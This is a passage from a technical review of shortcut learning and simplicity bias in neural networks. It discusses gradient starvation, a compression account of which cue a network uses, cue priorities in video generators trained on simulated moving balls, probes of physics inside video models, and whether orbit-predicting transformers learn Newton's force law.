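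Suppose a network sorts pictures into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and its output f is positive for one class and negative for the other. Classifiers commonly minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is

log(1 + exp(−yf)).

The gradient for any weight is a sum over pictures. Each picture's contribution is the effect of that weight on the output, multiplied by a factor of size

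α = 1/(1 + exp(yf)).

At the start of training f is close to zero, so α is about 0.5 for every picture. If the network then learns colour and reaches yf = 5 on most pictures, α for those pictures falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The weights that could detect shape learn from the same pictures, so their training signal is also about 75 times weaker than it would otherwise be. The network stops improving before it has learned much about shape.

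In a linear model, strengthening one cue can reduce how much another contributes to the output. Suppose colour and shape always agree with the label and enter the model with strengths a and b, so that yf = w₁a + w₂b. With weight decay L, training ends at w₁ = αa/L and w₂ = αb/L, and shape contributes αb²/L to the output. For b = 1 and L = 0.01, this contribution is 3.36 without colour, 1.96 if colour is as strong as shape, and 0.52 if colour is three times as strong. Shape is equally informative in all three cases, but in the last it contributes only one-tenth of the output, the same share as speed in the minimum-norm solution for the carts.

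Pezeshki and colleagues use the term gradient starvation for cases where making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to another. They derived that this happens in very wide networks, whose outputs depend almost linearly on their weights, when two features differ in strength and appear in the same examples, so that learning one affects the training signal for the other.

They also showed this with two crescent-shaped clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers moved the clusters slightly apart, leaving a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Training longer, using weight decay and switching the optimiser to Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

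The theory suggests that stopping the network from becoming so confident would help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the square of the output, so that pictures already classified by colour continue to provide a training signal. They tested this on digits coloured red or green, with colour matching the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. Random errors in the labels limited the best possible accuracy to 75 per cent. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with the penalty.

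The penalised network had also learned the colour cue. On pictures with colour but no digit, both networks gave the answer that colour had indicated in training, but the penalised one was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. The researchers used the test pictures to choose the strength of the penalty, so a developer who does not know how conditions will change would probably get a smaller benefit.

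Gradient starvation explains why learning the second cue stalls, but not the difference in strength that starts the process. The effect is also less direct when the simple cue is unreliable. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the noisy cue, the examples that the cue misclassified would have kept producing a strong gradient until the networks fitted them some other way.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* predicts an effect of batch size that does not follow from this mechanism. It models the training examples as players in a game, each of which strengthens either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the correct feature. Under the paper's assumptions, training on all examples at once favours the shortcut, and training on small random batches favours the correct feature. A test with coloured digits gave some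 support, because the gradients from individual pictures still grouped by colour after full-batch training but grouped by digit class after training with batches of 128. The two networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures differed by only one percentage point. The effect is unlikely to be general, because Shah and colleagues' search over batch sizes did not remove the shortcut and batch size makes no difference in the cart model.

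### Describing the rule and describing the data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which cue a network will use from the amount of training data. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels of N pictures to a receiver who already has the pictures. The sender can first describe a rule p for predicting the labels and then send whatever information the receiver still needs to recover the exact labels. The total length of this two-part code, in bits, is

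L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the cost of describing the rule and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. The theory assumes that a trained network behaves like the rule with the shortest total code.

If a rule needs h bits per label on average, the expected total is L + Nh. The cost of the rule is paid once, while the cost of its imprecision grows with every picture. A simple, imprecise rule therefore wins when data are scarce, and a complex, precise one wins above

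N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (h_simple − h_complex).

Suppose digit shape predicts the label perfectly, colour matches it 75 per cent of the time, and the shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule. Colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so the switch from colour to shape comes at about 3,700 pictures. If colour matches 95 per cent of the time, it leaves 0.29 bits and the switch comes at about 10,500.

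If both cues are equally precise, the denominator is zero and the switch never happens. More pictures of the same kind would therefore not have helped in the experiments with equally good cues, and the same is true of the clay films. The formula suggests why Shah and colleagues' networks might have kept the noisy cue. That cue was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so using it required an extra 0.1 bits per label. To switch to the complex rule, the networks would have needed ten examples for every additional bit that rule required. Marty and colleagues did not calculate a switching point for those data, so this is only a possible explanation.

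#### The test with colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below five. In one experiment, the digit's shape determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75 per cent of the time. As the theory predicted, networks trained on few pictures relied mainly on colour, and those trained on more pictures relied on shape.

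In another experiment, the unreliable cue was the complex one. Shape matched the label only 85 per cent of the time because of random errors. The pictures came from two equally common environments with opposite colour codes, so colour alone could not predict the label. But a column of pixels at the edge of each picture contained one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised which patterns belonged to which environment could use pattern and colour together to predict every label. That rule would fail in a new environment with different patterns.

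To predict a switch, the researchers first had to estimate how difficult each rule was to learn. They shuffled all the cues except one, so that only that cue predicted the label, and trained new networks on increasing numbers of pictures. At each stage they measured how much higher the network's loss was on the next pictures than the final network's loss. The sum of these differences is the estimated difficulty, which is low if a network can learn the cue from few examples.

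They then trained networks on data with all the cues present and shuffled one cue at a time in the test pictures. The network relied on the cue whose shuffling reduced accuracy most. They varied the reliability of the cues and the number of patterns, and the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. The networks changed gradually from one cue to the other. The theory predicts an abrupt change because it includes only rules that use separate sets of cues.

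#### When less data protects against an unreliable cue

In the watermark experiment, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data. More pictures let them learn to use the memorised patterns instead, which predicted the training labels better but would not work elsewhere.

A data set can therefore be too small or too large for a network to learn the reliable rule. It needs enough examples for a simple shortcut's errors to outweigh its simplicity, but not so many that the network learns a complex shortcut for its greater accuracy. The upper limit exists only if some unreliable cue predicts the training data better than the reliable rule does. Using less data would not help with the clay or the carts, where the shortcut is no harder to learn than the physical law.

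The predictions also assume that training runs long enough. Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) limited the number of training steps. The networks had to find a hidden subset of binary digits and determine whether it contained an odd or even number of ones. A Transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples did better than a larger one trained for 20,000 steps on 240,000 examples. The larger data set slowed learning so much that accuracy remained low even on the training examples. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, Transformers trained on more data could learn harder cues.

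### Measuring simplicity separately from the choice

Simplicity bias can explain which cue a network picks only if simplicity is measured independently of that choice. Otherwise, calling a cue "simple" just means that the network used it. The studies measure simplicity independently in different ways.

| Study | What makes a cue simple or strong | Where the measure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Few linear pieces in the best decision boundary | The design of the synthetic data |
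| Hermann and Lampinen | A linear readout recovers it well | The network before training |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | A strong direction in the gradients of the output | The network before training |
| Scimeca and colleagues | A small network can learn it | Separate networks trained on that cue |
| Morwani and colleagues | It depends on few directions of the input | The assumptions of the proof; for real images, the trained network |
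| Paren | Few binary digits in the input | The design of the data |
| Marty and colleagues | A network needs few examples to learn it | Separate networks trained on data where only that cue is informative |

Shah and colleagues assumed that the digits were simpler than the photographs, but did not count linear pieces for either. The assumption is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. Morwani and colleagues showed that networks trained on real photographs depended on a few input directions, even though the rest of the input was also informative. They found those directions by examining the trained networks, so their result describes which directions the networks used but does not predict them.

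Marty and colleagues' test is the most demanding, because it predicts how much data a switch requires and that prediction could have been far off. They found that networks favour cues that similar networks learn from few examples. This measure is close to what it is meant to explain, and it leaves open why some cues are easier to learn. They also tested only one kind of network, and a cue's difficulty can depend on the architecture. In Paren's experiments, Transformers coped better with noisy labels but had trouble with complex cues, while fully connected networks did the opposite. The Transformers were also much larger and used different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

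Researchers also have to separate how easy a cue is to extract from how well it predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity, varies them independently, and finds that a network can rely on a more available cue over a more predictive one. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut increased when the researchers made it agree with the label more often, so that measurement can't show whether a network relied on the cue because it was easy to extract or because it predicted the label well.

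Paren notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of simplicity, but expects the existing measures to give similar rankings outside specially constructed cases. They would differ in the cart model, where size has an advantage over speed because of its larger scale. A count of weights or linear pieces would rate the two as equally simple, but Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of strength would reflect the difference in scale.

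## Moving balls in generated video: speed against colour, size and shape

The pictures in the previous section contained only static cues. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested speed alongside such cues. They trained video generators on films of simple moving shapes and compared the generated motion with the motion physics requires. Predicting a dent in clay means producing a single number, but a generator has to place the ball in every later frame, so it normally needs the ball's speed.

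### Three motions and three opening frames

The films came from Box2D, a two-dimensional physics simulator. Each has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart, and shows a world ten units wide. In the simplest films, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. Others show two balls that collide and bounce apart without losing energy, or a ball that starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

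The generator receives the first three frames and produces the rest. One frame shows only where a ball is, but three are enough to work out its speed. In the collision videos, the balls meet only after the fourth frame, so those three frames show both balls' initial speeds.

The generator was a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise added to videos. To generate a video, it started from pure noise and removed a little at a time. It worked on videos compressed by a separate, previously trained network. Compressing and restoring a video hardly changed the measured speeds, so the compression did not discard the speed information.

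Kang and colleagues trained models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million weights on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The balls in these videos had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4 units per second. In the tests outside these ranges, the radius, the speed or both were smaller or larger, with speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.

### Accurate inside the training range, wrong outside it

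To score a generated film, the researchers located each ball from its coloured pixels, calculated its speed from the changes in position, and averaged the absolute difference from the correct speed. This measurement has an error of about 0.010 even on films directly from the simulator.

For a ball at constant speed, the smallest model trained on the fewest films had an error of 0.022 inside the training range. The 310-million-weight model trained on 3 million films reached 0.012, close to the limit of the measurement. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times larger.

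More data and larger models did not close this gap. As the number of films rose from 30,000 to 3 million, the 89.5-million-weight model's errors outside the range were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358. A model with 456 million weights did no better. Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator already trained on internet video, had errors of 0.051 inside the range and 0.908 outside after further training on the constant-speed films.

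Reading the speed from pixels does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the collision task, Kang and colleagues also gave the model the initial state as numbers or as a written description. Neither helped inside the training range. Outside it, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the text made them much larger.

Unlike in the clay example, the model needed speed to fit the training data, and the motion it generated followed the ball's speed closely as long as that speed was within the training range. The learned rule still counts as a shortcut, because the law that an undisturbed ball keeps its speed applies to both slow and fast balls.

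Which speeds are missing from the training data also matters. When the training films contained only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the model tended to make balls that started at intermediate speeds slow down or speed up towards one of those ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, it got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, it did well on unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by the training data, but badly on pairs beyond the edge of the data.

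### Imitation of the nearest training case

Kang and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the most similar training film instead of applying a general rule. To test this, they trained one model on films of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. They trained another on similar films, some of them flipped horizontally so that balls moved in both directions. Both models then had to continue films of slower balls, with speeds of 1 to 2.5.

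The model trained only on rightward motion kept the balls moving right but tended to make them too fast. The model trained with flipped videos sometimes reversed a slow ball, which moved right in the three opening frames and then turned back although nothing had touched it. Flipping introduced this new error even though it is a common way to add variety to training data and the law of constant speed is the same in both directions.

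The researchers' explanation is that a film of a ball moving left was sometimes the closest match. Velocity alone cannot account for this, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to the slowest rightward ball in training (a difference of 1.5) than to the slowest leftward one (a difference of 3.5). If the model does imitate the nearest film, its measure of similarity must include something else, such as the ball's position or size. The experiment shows that the flipped films changed the predictions, but not which training film the model imitated in each case.

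*Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a model that learns how a compressed representation of the scene changes over time, and that extrapolates much better than a video diffusion model. On five tasks modelled on those of Kang and colleagues, the difference between its errors inside and outside the training range was less than a twentieth of the diffusion model's. After training only on red balls moving right, it correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving left. The failure to extrapolate therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

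### Six contests between pairs of attributes

Kang and colleagues tested which similarities matter most by comparing colour, size, speed and shape in pairs, using videos of objects moving at constant speed. For each pair, they chose two values, or two separate ranges, of each attribute. They used two of the four possible combinations for training and the other two for testing.

In the test of colour against shape, the training films showed red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames of a test film showed a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square immediately afterwards. It also turned red squares into red balls. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases, so colour ranks above shape.

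| Contest | Training films | What changed in the test films |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Red balls and blue squares | Shape, in all 1,400 cases |
| Size and shape | Balls in one range of sizes, squares in another | Shape |
| Speed and shape | Slow balls and fast squares | Shape, in all 1,400 cases |
| Colour and size | Red balls of radius 0.7 and blue balls of radius 1.4 | Size, in all 202 cases |
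| Colour and speed | One colour at speed 1, the other at speed 4 | Speed |
| Size and speed | One size at speed 1, the other at speed 4 | Speed |

The count for speed and shape comes from a repeat with a different compression network, which gave the same result as the original contest.

In the comparison of colour and speed, each colour appeared at only one speed in training, so the model could fit the data without using speed, as with the clay films. When the opening frames of a test video showed a ball moving at a different speed, the model continued the video at a speed closer to the one paired with the ball's colour.

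The researchers rank the attributes in the order colour, size, speed, shape, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. When they repeated some tests with ranges of values instead of two extremes, colour still clearly took priority over speed. Slow balls in the colour of the fast ones sped up considerably, and no ball changed colour. But in the test of size against speed, the model kept both attributes in most test films and showed only a slight preference for size at the extremes. In the test of colour against size, the sizes shifted only a little.

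A control experiment supports the claim that colour caused these shifts. When every ball was red, so that colour no longer indicated size or speed, the model's predictions stayed accurate even for extreme values.

Speed ranked clearly below colour and narrowly below size, but above shape. Since shape is also static, this order does not support a general rule that static cues outrank dynamic variables. The three static cues ranked in the same order as in Scimeca and colleagues' pictures. There is no complexity measurement for speed in the films to compare with theirs, so it is unclear whether simplicity bias explains why speed ranks above shape.

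### How much of the image each attribute changes

Kang and colleagues propose that the model preserves the attributes that would alter the most pixels if they changed. Training penalises errors in the compressed video, so an attribute that affects much of the image may have more influence on which training videos count as similar. Changing an object's colour affects all of its pixels, while turning a ball into a square mostly affects the corners. This resembles the effect of scale in the cart model.

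To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the squares with rings. Turning a ring into a ball of the same colour requires filling the hole, which changes many more pixels than adding corners to a ball. The model no longer always preserved colour. It turned some red rings into red balls and others into blue rings. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because a fixed preference for colour over shape would have produced only red balls.

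However, the number of pixels that must change does not explain why the model keeps colour rather than size. Suppose the model is trained on small red balls and large blue ones, then given opening frames that show a small blue ball. It can match a training film by making the ball red or by enlarging it. Enlarging the ball from radius 0.7 to 1.4 quadruples its area, which changes three times as many pixels as recolouring it. Yet the model kept the colour and changed the size in every test case.

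The number of wrong pixels after a change of speed depends on when they are counted. If a ball moving at speed 1 suddenly moves at speed 4, it is only 0.3 units out of place in the next frame. The image changes only along the ball's edges, so fewer pixels are wrong than after a change of colour. After one second, the ball is three units out of place and no longer overlaps its correct position. If both positions are on screen, about twice as many pixels are then wrong as after a change of colour.

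The model learns from compressed films, in which distances may differ from distances in pixels. Kang and colleagues used pixel distances only as an illustration and recommend more precise measurements. The ring experiment makes it likely that the size of the visual change matters, but the full order still has no tested explanation.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The models can combine parts of different training films instead of only copying whole ones. In one experiment, half of the training films showed a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model could then generate a film in which both moved correctly at once. Such combinations sometimes failed, and the red ball could disappear after a collision if no training film had shown it bouncing.

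Kang and colleagues studied this ability on a larger scale with PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars, jars and grey balls, for 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, using 100,000 videos per combination. All objects started at rest, so the models needed only one opening frame.

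Ten people watched 100 generated films of the unseen combinations and judged from a first impression whether each obeyed physical laws. For the model with 456 million weights, they judged 67 per cent of films implausible after training on 6 combinations, 18 per cent after training on 30, and 10 per cent after training on all 60. For the model with 89.5 million weights, the rate after training on all 60 was 24 per cent, so a larger model also helped. On new films of combinations that had appeared in training, the rate was 2 or 3 per cent in every case.

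This is important evidence that more training can improve the physics. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the greater variety of combinations, but the number of films also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. The constant-speed results offer some indirect support for their interpretation, because a hundred times more films from the same range did not remove the error there.

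The two experiments also test different things. Even the smallest PHYRE training set included interactions between every pair of object types, so the test required new arrangements of familiar interactions, not speeds beyond the training range. Because viewers judged plausibility rather than measuring motion, a video with a moderately wrong speed could pass as plausible, but the same mistake would have raised the error in the constant-speed test.

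### Physics that probes can find inside video generators

A generator may compute the relevant physical quantity and still produce an incorrect video, so several groups have since looked for physical information inside large generators trained on general video collections. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process backwards, from existing videos to noise, and recorded the activations. They then tested whether linear probes could use these activations to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, in two sets of test videos, IntPhys and InfLevel.

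The experiments used the generators WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. Average probe accuracy for WAN was about 81 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. Probes of the compressed videos that the generators receive did no better than chance, so the signal arose inside the generators. This comparison alone does not show that training produced the signal.

Esmati and colleagues also used the falling-ball films of Kang and colleagues. A linear readout explained 88 per cent of the variance in launch speed for WAN and at least 99 per cent for the other two generators. These were different generators from the ones that had failed the speed tests, so the result does not show that speed was decodable in the failing models.

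How strong the signal appears depends on the test and the probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared the generator LTX-Video with V-JEPA and VideoMAE, two families of encoders, which represent videos but do not generate them. They tested the models on IntPhys2, a newer collection, and MVP, a set of closely matched video pairs. LTX-Video scored lowest on both with the most flexible probe, whereas the generators had outperformed the encoders in the experiments of Esmati and colleagues.

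On MVP, the probe of LTX-Video classified both videos correctly in 84 per cent of pairs in one run. This fell to 35 per cent when the researchers shuffled the frames and to 10 per cent when they repeated a single frame, so the probe relied heavily on motion and the order of events. On IntPhys2, shuffling the frames lowered the scores of every model except the encoder V-JEPA 2.1, whose scores stayed the same with two of the three kinds of probe.

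The signal is weaker in ordinary generated videos. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) fed videos from seven other generators into CogVideoX-2B. People had rated the videos for physical common sense. A probe ranked a plausible video above an implausible one about 65 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. Among videos from a single generator, the figure ranged from 53 to 71 per cent. A general measure of how well a video matched its description did not account for the signal.

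Tang and colleagues then used a small network trained on these activations to score and choose among several videos while CogVideoX-2B was still generating them. This gave the same physical consistency as generating four complete videos and choosing the best, in 37 per cent less time. In CogVideoX-5B, where selection alone helped little, they used the same kind of score to adjust the videos during generation, which substantially improved their physics. The generators' activations therefore contained information that ordinary generation did not fully use.

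A model's signal for whether an event is physically plausible need not consist of quantities such as speed and direction. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Speed could be decoded from the early layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through. The ability to separate possible from impossible events appeared at the same depth as direction, but used almost entirely different combinations of activations. This ability weakened towards the output, so a probe of the last layer alone would have underestimated it.

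Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested whether video generators use such quantities by trying to change them. They first recorded activations from Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 on simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls. Linear probes could decode speed, direction, momentum and gravity from these activations, in many cases much better than from the compressed videos.

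They then selected generated films in which a ball rolled left and pushed the activations towards the pattern that a probe associated with rolling right. This reversed some balls in all three generators, and in each it worked more often than a written instruction to roll right, which reversed 30 per cent of the balls in Wan 2.1, 4 per cent in Open-Sora and fewer than 2 per cent in CogVideoX. Pushing the activations towards the leftward pattern reversed none. The generators therefore use this representation of direction when they produce motion.

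No such result exists for speed, momentum or gravity. The successful change to direction used a separate adjustment at every position in the film. For the other quantities, Kneifl and colleagues had accurate probes only for averages over many positions, and adding those averaged patterns back did not steer the films. The method may be the reason. When Joseph and colleagues edited the direction of motion in an encoder, editing along a single probe direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while editing along all the relevant directions together reduced it to less than half a degree. Speed can be decoded from these generators, but it is still unknown whether they use it.

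## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the force

A planet, unlike the undisturbed balls in the generated videos, constantly changes speed and direction because its star's gravity pulls on it. A network can still predict the planet's positions accurately without calculating that pull, and researchers disagree about how to test whether the network has learned the law of gravity.

### Two ways to extend an orbit

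In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If the plane of the orbit is known, five constants determine every future position: half the ellipse's length a, its eccentricity e (zero for a circle), its orientation, the period T, and the time t₀ of the closest approach to the star. Enough past positions reveal all five. To find the planet at time t, one solves Kepler's equation,

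E − e sin E = 2π(t − t₀)/T,

for the angle E. This angle gives the planet's place on the ellipse and its distance from the star, r = a(1 − e cos E). No step involves a force.

Isaac Newton's law instead gives the planet's acceleration at each moment. It points towards the star and has size GM/r², where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

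Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. This rule needs only a short stretch of the past, but it needs the acceleration again at every step.

For a single planet, Kepler's orbits and Newton's inverse-square force are equivalent descriptions. Shi (2026), in *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square Law*, derives the force from Kepler's ellipse and area laws, and the orbits from the force. In terms of Kepler's constants, the acceleration is 4π²a³/(T²r²), where a is the semi-major axis, T the period and r the distance from the Sun. The constants and the time already determine the planet's next position, so the fit does not need the force. The constants resemble a static cue, although a single position doesn't reveal them.

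### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary systems. Each system had one to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The orbits' semi-major axes ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. The planets did not affect one another. The researchers generated the training paths by solving Kepler's equation, without calculating any forces.

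They recorded the positions once a week in half of the systems and once every six months in the other half. Because the transformer worked with discrete symbols, called tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The transformer had 109 million weights and was trained to predict the next token in 10 million sequences, which contained 20 billion tokens in total.

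The network's predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. After 100 steps, with the network building on its own predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

These data make Newton's rule hard to apply. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the acceleration term for one week is about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. At 30 AU, it is about a thousandth of a bin, which is too small to detect after rounding unless the network combines many positions. With six-month steps, a planet at the Earth's distance completes half an orbit between observations, so the short-step formula is no longer accurate. Fitting an ellipse to a long history of positions avoids both problems.

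### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics or only how to continue orbits. They examined how it learned new tasks rather than reading quantities from its activations. Learning new tasks can show a network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. If the network represents an orbit by its Newtonian state (the masses and the planet's relative position and velocity), it should give similar answers for similar states in new tasks that depend smoothly on the state.

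The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. The researchers create 100 small tasks with 100 examples each. In each task, the correct output is a randomly chosen linear function of the state.
2. They train a separate copy of the orbit predictor on each task. Researchers call such further training of an already trained network fine-tuning.
3. They run all 100 copies on the same 2,000 new inputs.
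4. For pairs of inputs, they measure how much the copies' answers differ. In its simplest form, the similarity of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²], where m is a fine-tuned copy and the average runs over the tasks.
5. They repeat the measurement with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and check whether the pairs that are similar for the oracle are also similar for the network.

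The match was poor. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

This result depends partly on the choice of tasks. A network that represented the ellipse's constants and the time would have much the same information as one that represented position and velocity. But a linear function of position and velocity is a complicated function of those quantities, and 100 examples may be too few to learn it. The low score shows that the network does not readily extrapolate from Newton's variables, position and velocity, but it doesn't rule out that the network represents the orbit with Kepler's, the ellipse's constants and the time.

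A network's score on the probe gives some indication of how useful it will be for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to five types of network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Networks with better scores tended to do better on new tasks that depended on the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but its version frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so it had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move but not necessarily the rest.

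### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the orbit predictor could predict the force. They fine-tuned it on the paths of the solar system's eight planets, giving it the true force vector at 1 per cent of the points. It did poorly at the remaining points. Given the same examples, a simple method that looked up the two most similar true states predicted the force well.

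In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 9,000 systems and applied it to 1,000 others, for which the training data included only two values each. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including

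F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

When the researchers repeated the procedure with the method that used the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe the output of one fine-tuned network, and three of them do not contain the distance r. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the training data, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) changes by only a few parts in a million from the lightest planet to the heaviest, so the formula is nearly constant. The results are strong evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they only weakly support the idea that the network contained several other laws.

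The comparison with the oracle is also uneven because the oracle received each planet's mass. The network could not learn this mass from the positions, since a planet's mass had no effect on its path in these simulations. The two known forces in each test system gave the network only indirect information about the masses. Vafa and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies move around their common centre, so their paths reveal both masses. The network still did poorly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

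### Whether fine-tuning damages what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network being examined and can destroy physical information it had already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze its weights and fitted a linear probe to the activations at its tenth block of layers. The probe used the same weights at every time step to predict the force at the next one, which limited its ability to work out the force by itself.

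They compared this probe with other methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe of the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small nonlinear probe of the frozen network | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

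Full fine-tuning changed the weights in the later layers by about 10 per cent, and their activations no longer resembled the original ones. Among the units that changed most, the strongest correlations with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erased the dynamic variables and kept a static one.

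They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. But fixing the star's mass would not remove the need for distance, because the acceleration would then depend only on distance. A more likely reason is the scaling of the forces. In the solar system test, Vafa and colleagues divided the forces on each planet by the largest force in its sequence. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3 per cent, so its scaled force always lies between 0.93 and 1. For planets with nearly circular orbits, the network could therefore fit the examples almost perfectly without using distance, just as the clay network could ignore speed.

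Neither explanation accounts for the five formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with varied stars and unscaled forces. Internò and colleagues also used fine-tuning steps five times as large as those Vafa and colleagues selected for the solar system test, and twice as large as any that Vafa's group tried. Larger steps usually change a network more, so fine-tuning in the original test may have damaged the network less.

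The frozen probe's results are evidence that the force could be approximately decoded from the network, but weaker evidence that the network had learned an inverse-square law. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 0.1/r² plus a sine term as the best formula. The simplest formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. In the solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its average error for Uranus was about 70 per cent. Internò and colleagues compared the probe with one fitted to the raw positions, but not with a probe of an untrained transformer, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

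Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested this with a simulation of an exploding star, which their networks predicted poorly. Probes of the frozen networks recovered the gas's internal energy with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, probably because the network learned the quantity during the test. For a turbulent layer of gas, the two methods gave almost the same result, 0.83 and 0.81. Fine-tuning therefore measures how well a network can learn a new task from a given amount of data, which matters for reusing the network but can differ from what it had learned beforehand.

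### How much of the past the network receives

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the design of the network and its inputs. They first suspected the division of space into bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins have initially unrelated lists. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear readout from these lists explained only 86 per cent of the variance in each coordinate, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters.

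Liu and colleagues argue that the network could not calculate the force without a better map, because the force depends on distance. This is probably too strong, because they examined only the representation at the input, and later layers can build a more precise one from it. The network's accurate predictions and the frozen probe's results suggest that the later layers did this.

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the planet's positions as continuous numbers. All stars had the same mass, in units where GM = 1, and each sequence of 100 positions covered at least one full orbit. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this problem.

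They then varied the context length, the number of past positions available for each prediction. With two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.999, and the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Between these lengths, recovery of the force gradually worsened as the context grew, while recovery of the ellipse improved.

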